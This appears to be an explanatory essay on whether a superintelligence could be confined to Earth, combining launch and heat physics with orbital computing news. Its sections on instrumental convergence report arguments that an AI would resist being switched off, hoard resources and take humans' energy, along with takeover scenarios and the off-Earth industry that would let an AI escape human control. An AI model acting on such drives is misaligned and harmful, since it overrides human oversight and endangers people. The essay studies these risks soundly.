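# Could a superintelligence be confined to Earth, and would that make it more dangerous to humans?

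## What does it mean for a superintelligence to be confined to Earth?

A superintelligence is an artificial system, or a group of such systems acting together, that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. A superintelligence would need resources, mainly energy and matter, to do anything, and nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system is outside Earth. Much of the writing on how one might treat humans starts from these two points.

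The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a 2017 conference speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), said he expects AIs to expand into space because most resources are there. The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, infers that they may then leave most of Earth to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that machines with no concern for humans would take Earth's resources along with everything else. All three assume that the machines can leave Earth. If they cannot, the only resources available to them are on the planet humans already use.

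### Cannot leave, will not leave, not yet able to leave

A system is confined to Earth, in the strict sense, if it is physically unable to build and run its own machinery off the planet. A system that can launch a few rockets may still be confined. Humans have operated satellites for decades, and companies are now trying to put data centres in orbit, but all that hardware depends on Earth for replacements. A superintelligence with a thousand satellites still needs Earth if it must resupply them from the ground. It stops needing Earth once it has a self-sustaining off-Earth industry, meaning machinery in space that can make, repair and power itself without supplies from the planet.

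People who predict that a superintelligence will stay on Earth may mean different things. One is that it cannot leave, because a law of nature or a practical barrier that no ingenuity can overcome keeps its machinery here. This limit would apply permanently to every superintelligence, whatever its goals. Such a system would only ever have Earth's energy and materials to use.

A superintelligence could also be confined to Earth in the sense that it could leave but will not. Its goals may concern something on Earth, such as running a city's water supply, and a mine on the Moon would not help with that. Or its owners may have forbidden it to leave. This kind of confinement is much less secure than being unable to leave. An order lasts only as long as someone can enforce it, and even if one system has no interest in space, the next may have different goals.

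The remaining possibility is that it cannot leave yet. This is close to certain for the first superintelligence, which would presumably begin in data centres that humans built, on electricity that humans supply. How long this period would last is unknown. The Spectator's review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retells their story of a machine called Sable, whose generators and factories multiply until the oceans boil and the last people die, after which Sable goes out into space. Bardi also describes humans and AIs competing for land on Earth before the AIs find better energy sources elsewhere, but he calls the competition transient and expects people to come through it. In both accounts the machines eventually leave Earth. The disagreement is about what happens to people before then, so showing that machines can reach space would not resolve it.

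Whether a superintelligence can leave Earth is a question for physics and engineering. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but on factors such as the energy needed to escape Earth's gravity, the heat that machinery gives off and the time a signal takes to travel between planets. What would follow for humans if it could or could not leave is a separate question, and that answer depends a great deal on goals.

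The ability to leave Earth might lower the danger to humans because, as Bardi argues, richer resources elsewhere make a struggle over Earth less worthwhile. It might also raise the danger, since a system with its own industry in space no longer needs human miners or power stations. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Steve Omohundro (2013) expects advanced systems to explore space because most resources are there, and also to take what others already hold, by means ranging from trade to murder.

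Confinement is just as ambiguous. James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, argued in an extract from his book *Novacene* in Nautilus that machines on Earth would need living things to keep the planet cool, and so would not fight us. In an essay excerpted by Mind Matters (2022), AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter foresee AI competing with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth, which would be worst if AIs had only Earth's energy to use. The economics writer Noah Smith also sees scarcity as the problem, and proposes developing space sooner so that humans and AIs have less reason to compete.

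"Containment" has another meaning in computer science. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. This result limits how well software can be checked in advance and has no bearing on whether a machine can leave Earth.

### Why a system would seek resources at all

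The usual argument that machines would compete for sunlight is based on instrumental goals, which are things worth seeking because they help with almost any other aim. A machine could therefore compete for sunlight without having a human desire for power.

Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a chess-playing robot that becomes dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. In his 2013 version, the robot's utility function, the rule by which it scores possible outcomes, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its search for good moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. The utility function doesn't penalize theft or violence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,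 says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following the reasoning about being switched off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without feeling any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

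Resources are on the list because they give an agent more options. Joseph Carlsmith makes roughly this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), citing an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps lying around. The hiders also learned to lock the ramps away, because the seekers could climb them, though the ramps were of no obvious use to the hiders themselves. So an agent may have a reason to control something merely because a rival could use it, and a superintelligence might treat human power stations or rockets the same way even if it had better ones. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the players did, and that the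 trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

One critic of the thesis, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, used decision theory in a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* to work out what an agent with randomly chosen basic desires would do. He concluded that such an agent is no more likely than not to pursue most items on Bostrom's list, including the acquisition of resources. Part of his argument considers a single choice on its own, which seems to measure the wrong thing, because resources are useful for the later choices they make possible. But Gallow is right that the thesis needs more support than a plausible story about chess. It describes a tendency across many goals, so a system with a particular goal may be an exception.

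None of this requires hostility. The important case is an indifferent system, one that neither values nor opposes human survival for its own sake. Stephen Hawking's example, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), is a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill and drowns the ants without having anything against them. Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent system could be indifferent, since more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He claims only that such combinations are logically possible, which leaves open how likely developers are to produce an indifferent superintelligence.

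### Goals that a planet could satisfy

Even an indifferent system might need few resources, depending on its goal. Two of Bostrom's examples of inhuman goals illustrate this, although he uses them for another purpose. Counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay is a bounded goal, one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. A system could finish the count without affecting anyone beyond the beach. Calculating the digits of pi indefinitely is an unbounded goal, because additional computers would always yield more digits.

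Confinement would barely affect the sand counter, but it would leave the system calculating pi with one planet's worth of computers instead of a solar system's.

A goal can look bounded when it isn't. Cohen and Hutter imagine a system that is rewarded only when a camera detects the number 1. It could put a printed card in front of the camera, but it is trying to maximize the probability that the camera will keep detecting a 1 forever. That probability never quite reaches certainty, so the system can always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or people who interfere. The sand counter has the same problem if its goal includes getting the count right, because it can always count again. A goal is bounded in practice only if the system stops trying at some level of confidence.

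Smith's more hopeful idea in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), is that an AI able to rewrite its own utility function could simply make itself content. Economists call this a bliss point, beyond which more of anything adds no utility. An AI at its bliss point would have no use for unlimited land or energy, and Smith suggests giving fairly capable AIs the power to reach it. He sees a faint version of this in rich societies, where people's consumption of goods has levelled off and shifted towards services.

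Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a system might not use that power, because it would judge the change by its current goal. A chess robot considering whether to become content with doing nothing would foresee less chess in the future and decline. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent whose final goals include having certain values. Smith's proposal could work on a system that cares more about its own satisfaction than about anything in the outside world. Whether a system would use that power therefore depends on how developers build it, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would.

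Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing systems would last even if somebody built them. His practical argument is that if OpenAI's new model escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. This is persuasive as long as developers are competing to build the most capable system, and Yudkowsky himself names an international treaty as the way out. His theoretical argument is that a system satisfied with a good enough result might get it by building a successor that pursues the best possible result. But the first system might just as well do the minimum and stop, and the argument doesn't establish which is more likely.

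### How much of the Sun's energy reaches Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, in all directions. By the time the light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share it intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's output, or roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun emits as much energy in one second as Earth intercepts in 70 years.

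Human bodies need very little even of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Yudkowsky estimates that a person uses 100 watts and all of humanity uses 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing food takes far more, because crops turn only a small fraction of sunlight into anything people can eat.

These numbers are why Bardi can think of Earth as hardly worth a fight. Yudkowsky starts from the same ratio and asks what a system would give up by leaving Earth alone. Suppose the system has built a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors around the Sun, that could capture all of the Sun's output. Letting Earth's share of sunlight through would then mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy. The loss is tiny, but an indifferent system with an unbounded goal would get nothing in return for it.

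To spare humans, a superintelligence would have to give up a share of what it could otherwise obtain, and the size of that share depends heavily on whether it can leave Earth. Suppose people and the plants and animals they live on need half of the sunlight reaching Earth. That is about two parts in ten billion of the power available to a system with a complete swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, but half of the power available to a system that can never leave Earth and has no other power source. A system that has just begun to build in space is much closer to the second case. Even when its collectors in space gather as much sunlight as the whole Earth intercepts, which would already require an enormous construction project, leaving people their half would still mean giving up a quarter of its total power.

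## Could gravity, energy or debris stop machines from leaving Earth?

Earth's gravity is too weak to confine a superintelligence. Humans have been sending machines away from the planet for good since 1959, using nothing better than chemical rockets. The energy needed is also small. To leave Earth without any further push, an object near the surface has to move at the escape velocity,

v = √(2GM / R) ≈ 11.2 km/s

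where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are Earth's mass and radius. One kilogram moving at that speed has a kinetic energy of ½v², which is 63 megajoules, or 17 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs less than two dollars. The sunlight that reaches Earth in one second carries enough energy to send off 2.7 million tonnes.

### Why rockets are so large

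Rockets need far more energy than this because they carry their own propellant. A kilogram of propellant releases only about 10 to 13 megajoules when it burns, so it could never lift itself out of Earth's gravity. A rocket works by throwing most of its propellant away as exhaust, which speeds up whatever is left. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for this in 1903:

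Δv = v_ex × ln(m₀ / m_f)

Here Δv is the change in the rocket's speed, v_ex is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m_f is its mass once the propellant is used up. Because of the logarithm, each extra kilometre per second multiplies the required lift-off mass by the same factor.

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. A rocket also loses roughly 1.6 km/s to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so it needs a total velocity change (Δv) of about 9.4 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 3.43 km/s, its mass at launch must be e^(9.4 / 3.43), or about 15.5, times its mass after the propellant is burned. Propellant then makes up 94% of the rocket's launch mass, and the remaining 6% has to include the tanks and engines as well as the payload.

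*Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* (Hippke, 2018) calculates that a rocket with the same exhaust speed must weigh at least about 26 tonnes at launch for every tonne it brings to escape velocity. A real rocket must weigh more, because the calculation ignores the weight of the rocket's structure. The Saturn V weighed 68 tonnes for every tonne it sent to the Moon, and SpaceX's Falcon Heavy weighs 83 tonnes for every tonne of payload.

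Propellant is cheap, and most of the cost of a launch is hardware and labour. Launches currently cost between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. That is roughly a thousand times the price of the electricity mentioned above, but reusing the hardware greatly lowers it. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, could cut the cost of reaching low orbit to $60 per kilogram if each component flew ten times, and to $15 if each flew a hundred times.

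Gravity might prevent a civilisation from leaving a heavier planet. Hippke uses the example of Kepler-20 b, a rocky planet with nearly ten times Earth's mass. Its escape velocity is about 27.1 km/s, only 2.4 times Earth's, but the required ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its mass without fuel rises from 26 to about 2,700. Allowing for a realistic structure, he estimates that a mission like Apollo would need a rocket of about 400,000 tonnes there. He puts the practical limit for chemical rockets at around ten Earth masses. On a world with ten times Earth's surface gravity, each launch would use up a sizable fraction of the planet as fuel.

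Even then, there are other ways to leave the planet. *A Tether-Assisted Space Launch System for Super-Earths* (2018) proposes a momentum-exchange tether, a long rotating cable in orbit that catches a spacecraft and flings it onwards. The rocket could then need to supply 40% less speed. By Hippke's formula, that would reduce the ratio on Kepler-20 b from 2,700 to about 115, which is close to what rockets on Earth manage. Hippke also mentions nuclear rockets as an option. Strong gravity would delay a civilisation's first launches, but it probably wouldn't confine a superintelligence for long.

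### Could debris close the way out?

In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites carrying data centres. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the plan, and that the objections included the risk that satellites would collide or fail to come down safely. In the worst case, fragments from one collision would destroy other satellites and create more fragments, a chain reaction called the Kessler syndrome.

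Debris is a much greater threat to a satellite that stays in orbit than to a rocket passing through. Suppose the debris became so thick that an average satellite survived only a month, or about 43,000 minutes. Nobody would run a data centre there, but a rocket of similar size that crossed the same region in ten minutes would have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being hit. A rocket with a hundred times the area would have a chance of about 1 in 43, which most launch companies would want to avoid but a system with plenty of rockets could accept.

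The calculation assumes that debris is equally thick at every altitude. But thin air drags fragments out of the lowest orbits within a few years, while at 1,000 km they can stay up for centuries. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) puts SpaceX's satellites at 500 to 1,002 km, so a chain reaction near the top of that range could ruin those orbits for a very long time. It would also cause trouble for rockets waiting in orbit to refuel. Debris could therefore end the use of data centres around Earth, but machines bound for the Moon or Mercury could still leave.

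### Radiation and heat

Radiation gradually wears out chips, and a single particle can flip a bit and corrupt a calculation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured both effects by exposing a TPU, Google's AI chip, to a proton beam. Their work was for Google's Project Suncatcher, which is investigating whether AI could run on groups of solar-powered satellites. They estimate that a chip in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, equivalent to about 13 years in orbit. One chip received 15,000 rad, equivalent to about 100 years, without any permanent failure from the accumulated dose.

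Flipped bits are more of a problem. The researchers saw about one undetected error for every 17 rad, or about nine per chip per year. They consider this acceptable for running a finished model (inference), because a chip that gave one answer per second would get only about one in three million wrong. Training is more sensitive to errors because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for months. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have an undetected error about every six minutes. The researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

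*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection against radiation, including error-correcting memory, repeating the most important calculations, saving progress at intervals and checking whether results are plausible. These measures use some computing power. Machines farther from Earth would also lose the partial protection of its magnetic field and need thicker shielding. Shielding is expensive to launch, but a system that could dig on the Moon or an asteroid could use the plentiful rock there instead.

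Cooling sounds harder than it is. There is no air or water in space to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = A × σ × T⁴

where A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, applies this at 370 K (97 °C), the temperature at which SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says AI chips are meant to operate. Each square metre then radiates about 1,060 watts. A satellite using 250 kilowatts would need 235 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel of 118 square metres that radiated from both sides.

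SpaceX's design comes close to this. Szondy describes satellites of up to 250 kilowatts with 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. By the formula, those radiators would have to run at about 376 K (103 °C). Real radiators would have to be somewhat hotter, because no surface radiates perfectly and radiators in low orbit also absorb heat from Earth. That leaves little margin at full power. At a cooler 300 K (27 °C), the radiator panel would have to be 272 square metres. That is still less than half the area of the solar panels, which would be about 625 square metres, assuming van Berkel's yield of 400 watts per square metre.

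The comparison with solar panels holds at any size, because a satellite that runs on sunlight never has to shed more heat than the energy it collected as light. A flat plate that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, absorbs all the light that hits it and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C. A designer could in principle spread chips across the back of the solar panels and do without separate radiators. Cooling adds weight to a computer in space but doesn't limit how many computers there can be, whereas waste heat may limit the number on Earth.

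### Computing in orbit in late 2026

Very little AI hardware has flown in space so far. In November 2025 SpaceX launched Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite from the American startup Starcloud, carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. The company says it used the satellite to train an AI model and run a version of Google's Gemini, according to *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Starcloud-2, planned for January 2027, should generate about 8 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times as much as Starcloud-1. Starcloud-3 would follow, a three-tonne craft of about 200 kilowatts. CNA's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at $2.3 billion in latest funding* gives the company's eventual target as 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing.

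Google's first Suncatcher satellite, built with the satellite company Planet, reached orbit at the beginning of October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). By the end of that month it had produced a haiku, which *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. The satellite carries four TPUs but generates only 1 kilowatt, so it can run just one at a time, for about 20 minutes (Business Today, *Google's AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*). A single modern rack of AI chips on the ground uses 120 kilowatts.

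Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. It has also booked a dedicated flight on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket for early 2029. Each satellite on that flight should have about as much computing power as one data-centre rack, according to Kiến Thức's *Google dùng tên lửa của Blue Origin đưa trung tâm AI*, a Vietnamese report on the deal.

SpaceX's plan is far larger. The company has a licence but has not yet launched any of the satellites, and the first is due by November 2033, according to Szondy. A million satellites using 250 kilowatts each would need 250 gigawatts, which is enormous by the standards of present computing but only about one part in 700,000 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Musk was more optimistic about timing in an October 2025 statement quoted by van Berkel, in which he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to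 produce AI computing within two to three years.

Van Berkel, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, doubts this. He compares a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground, which costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, with 8,000 satellites in orbit. Launching the satellites would cost $15 billion to $29 billion at today's prices, or $2 billion if prices fell to $200 per kilogram. Both launch estimates rely on Musk's claim that satellites can supply 100 kilowatts per tonne. Van Berkel's own figures for Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites, imply about 50 kilowatts per tonne, which would double the launch cost. Free sunlight would save at most about $0.6 billion a year, which is what the data centre on the ground spends on energy.

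The greater difficulty is getting the satellites to work together. To train an AI, thousands of racks have to keep averaging their results. In van Berkel's model, the cables in a data centre on the ground can carry 28,800 terabytes per second between the two halves of its racks. Satellites linked by lasers as fast as Starlink's current ones can carry 2.25 terabytes per second if they fly in a flat grid, or 10 if they fly in a cube. He concludes that training would cost over a hundred times more in orbit, though he calls the model crude and the figure a rough indication. Inference looks more promising, because a single satellite can handle a query by itself.

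Faster lasers would close part of the gap between networks in orbit and those on the ground. Google's design calls for links a hundred times faster than the ones van Berkel assumes, and its researchers have reached about a twelfth of the design speed in each direction in the laboratory. Van Berkel thinks such a network would still be worse than one on the ground, and that even ten years is an optimistic estimate for competitive training in orbit.

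Google's researchers also think it will take time. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that trend continues, which would require about 180 Starship flights a year, the price could reach $200 per kilogram around 2035. They calculate that launching solar power at that price would cost about as much per kilowatt each year as electricity for a data centre on the ground.

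These estimates are useful for predicting what companies will do in the next decade, but less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do. A system that wanted computers people could not easily reach might pay more for them. The networking problem comes from splitting the computer among thousands of small satellites, and one large station could use ordinary cables instead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rejected that option partly because humans or robots would have to assemble the station in space. That is a good reason for Google in 2026, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence with capable robots.

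### Why factories are harder than rockets

Satellites in low orbit last about five years, according to van Berkel, so SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day to keep a million working. If people stopped the launches, most of the fleet would be gone within a few years. A superintelligence running on those satellites would remain confined to Earth until it had a self-sustaining industry off Earth. The researcher Sergey Ivliev, whose work appears in Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, calls this threshold Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry.

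Chips are probably the hardest thing to make. The machines that print the most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each has more than 100,000 parts. Thousands of suppliers make those parts, using machine tools and very pure materials from other suppliers. A chip plant also needs many other kinds of machines. Launching one plant would not be enough, because its machines would wear out and it couldn't make new ones.

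A superintelligence might shorten this chain by designing machines with fewer kinds of parts or by using worse chips. Chips like those of the 1980s can be made with much simpler equipment and would be good enough to control a digging robot, although running a superintelligence would take vast numbers of them.

Another way around the problem is to import chips, which weigh very little, and make everything heavy in space. If only one millionth of the machinery's mass had to come from Earth, an industry weighing a billion tonnes would need 1,000 tonnes of imports, or about five Starship flights. But an industry that used up all of Mercury would need 330 trillion tonnes, which would take 330 million years to launch at the million tonnes a year that Musk hopes to reach. So a system could build a very large industry in space and still depend on a few factories on Earth, and whoever controlled those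 factories could stop it from growing.

### Factories that copy themselves

The usual proposal for building such an industry is a seed factory, a small plant that makes copies of itself from local materials. A 1980 NASA study described one for the Moon. The seed would weigh about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and workshops would turn these into parts for assembly robots to put together. After about a year there would be two factories, and both could start on another copy.

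Doubling quickly produces enormous numbers. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, and a 100-tonne seed has a mass of 10⁵ kilograms. The number of doublings n that it takes to get from one to the other is

n = log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁵) ≈ 61.5

so 62 doublings are enough. If each took a year, the factories would outweigh Mercury within a human lifetime, provided they didn't run out of energy or rock. After only 20 doublings they would weigh about 100 million tonnes, which is already more than people could supply by rocket at any price now in prospect.

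The time each doubling would take is very uncertain. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a self-copying space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, based partly on NASA's lunar factory. Its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would be slow to gather fuel for its fusion reactor. At that rate, 62 doublings would take 31,000 years. Near the Sun, solar power would remove the delay in gathering fuel.

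Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it must be possible because living things copy themselves. They describe an acorn, which weighs about a gram, as a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. From such examples, they settle on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, and keep Freitas's figure of 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

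Acorns prove that the laws of physics allow small self-copying machines. They are weaker evidence about self-copying factories in space, because an oak tree grows in air, water and soil that other living things have been improving for hundreds of millions of years, and it doesn't have to make computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves say it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when or how anyone could build it.

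### From Mercury to a Dyson swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg studied how easily a civilisation could spread through the universe. Their plan starts with taking Mercury apart and using half of its material to build a Dyson swarm. If that half became mirrors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, each square metre could weigh 3.92 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, since a mirror could be a much thinner film on a light frame.

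The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The calculation assumes that the system turns a third of the sunlight into usable power and uses a tenth of that power to launch material into space, at nine megajoules per kilogram. Turning the material into solar collectors and moving them into orbit then takes five years. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more material.

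Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of mirror yields 3 gigawatts of usable power. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms per second off Mercury, or about 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of mirror. The mirror area grows roughly 670-fold every five years, so six rounds, or 30 years, are enough to enclose the Sun. This agrees well with Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, in which Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

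The total energy required is not an obstacle. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes.

One of Armstrong and Sandberg's two main assumptions is that any task people can perform can also be automated, including building new factories. They suggest that humans might achieve this over the next few millennia. The assumption is more plausible for a superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at designing the machines, though it would still have to build and test them.

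The other assumption is more doubtful, because Armstrong and Sandberg's model treats energy as the only limit on growth. Processing always takes five years, whether the material is five million tonnes or half a planet, so the mines and refineries must also multiply 670-fold every five years, doubling about every six and a half months. If the factories took five years to double instead, a 100-tonne seed would need about 310 years to reach Mercury's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. That is true on astronomical timescales, but the difference between 31 years and 310 would matter a great deal to people living on Earth at the time.

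The plan then uses the swarm to launch replicating probes at other galaxies. Carrying launch fuel would be very inefficient because a probe would have to accelerate the fuel too, so fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, would fire the probes. Each probe would then need a rocket only to slow down when it arrives. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would still take a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes. To allow for collisions with dust, the plan calls for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

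| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of probe with 30 g replicator | Speed, as share of light's | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy, as time of the swarm's full output | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

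The six hours in the paper's title is the figure for fusion with a 30-gram replicator. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the same launches would take the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years. Sending a few probes to nearby stars would need only a tiny fraction of either amount, so a system that had built the swarm could leave the solar system even if the replicator were as heavy as Freitas's.

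## How much computing could Earth hold before it overheats?

A superintelligence that stayed on Earth couldn't keep adding computers forever, even with unlimited electricity. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. When machines release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away. The amount of computing Earth could hold therefore depends on how much heat each calculation produces and how much warming the superintelligence, or anyone able to stop it, would accept.

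### The least heat a calculation can produce

Most of the heat from today's chips comes from losses that better designs could reduce, such as those caused by resistance in wires. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a loss that no design can avoid if the computer erases information.

A box containing a single gas molecule can store one bit. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. It can take out the partition between the halves and push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule in a volume V at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT / V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work from the full volume of the box down to half of it gives

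W = ∫ (kT / V) dV = kT × ln 2

The surroundings keep the molecule at the same temperature throughout, so it gains no energy and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K (27 °C) this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Landauer limit is the least energy it takes to erase one bit at a given temperature, in any kind of memory. In *Engines of Parsimony*, the Cambridge mathematician Hannah Earley (2020) traces the limit to the fact that the laws of physics never destroy information. If a computer turns two different states into the same state, the information about which one it started in must go somewhere else, normally into random motion in the surroundings. Ordinary chips do this all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate doesn't keep track of which.

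Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but refrigerating the computer wouldn't help on Earth, because even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

Today's computers use far more energy than the limit, so chips could become much more efficient before it mattered. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of a single transistor switch at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is 3,500 times the limit. Earley estimates that conventional computers use about 100 million times the limit per bit. The two figures probably differ because a useful operation involves many transistors and moving a lot of data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the limit as a conceptual benchmark far beyond current hardware.

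### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in the 1970s that such a machine could run any program. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs the program backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state.

Reversible computers would still produce some heat. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proves that a computer in contact with warm surroundings keeps picking up errors, and correcting them releases heat. The heat per step falls as the machine slows down. The greatest number of steps per second is then proportional to

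√(heat released per second × amount of hardware)

Within a fixed heat limit, a hundred times as much hardware, with each part running at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times as much computing. So heat alone would not cap total computing, but the material needed would grow faster than the computing gained.

Engineers have barely started building reversible computers. The London startup Vaire Computing has built a prototype called Ice River, which recovers part of the energy it uses and feeds it into later operations (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* puts the saving at about 30%. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) questions whether reversible logic can save much energy in conventional chips, because 30 to 60% of their energy goes into wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them. But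 *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) argues that reversible computing is the only known way for general digital computers to get past the limits of ordinary ones.

The objection about wires is a good reason not to expect large energy savings soon, but it is weaker against a superintelligence, which could redesign the whole machine. Still, nobody has shown that large reversible computers are practical, so the estimates below assume ordinary computers that erase bits.

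### A heat budget of one percent

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight it intercepts, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If machines were allowed to add 1% to that, they could use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2.4 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface.

Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so Earth has to warm by only about 0.25% (a factor of 1.01^(1/4)) to radiate 1% more. Its emission temperature, the temperature at which a perfect radiator of the same size would give off as much heat, is about 255 K, so the budget would raise it by about 0.6 K.

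Feedbacks would amplify the surface warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by roughly 3 K. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would warm it by nearly 2 K, which would be serious for people but would not come close to ending life on Earth.

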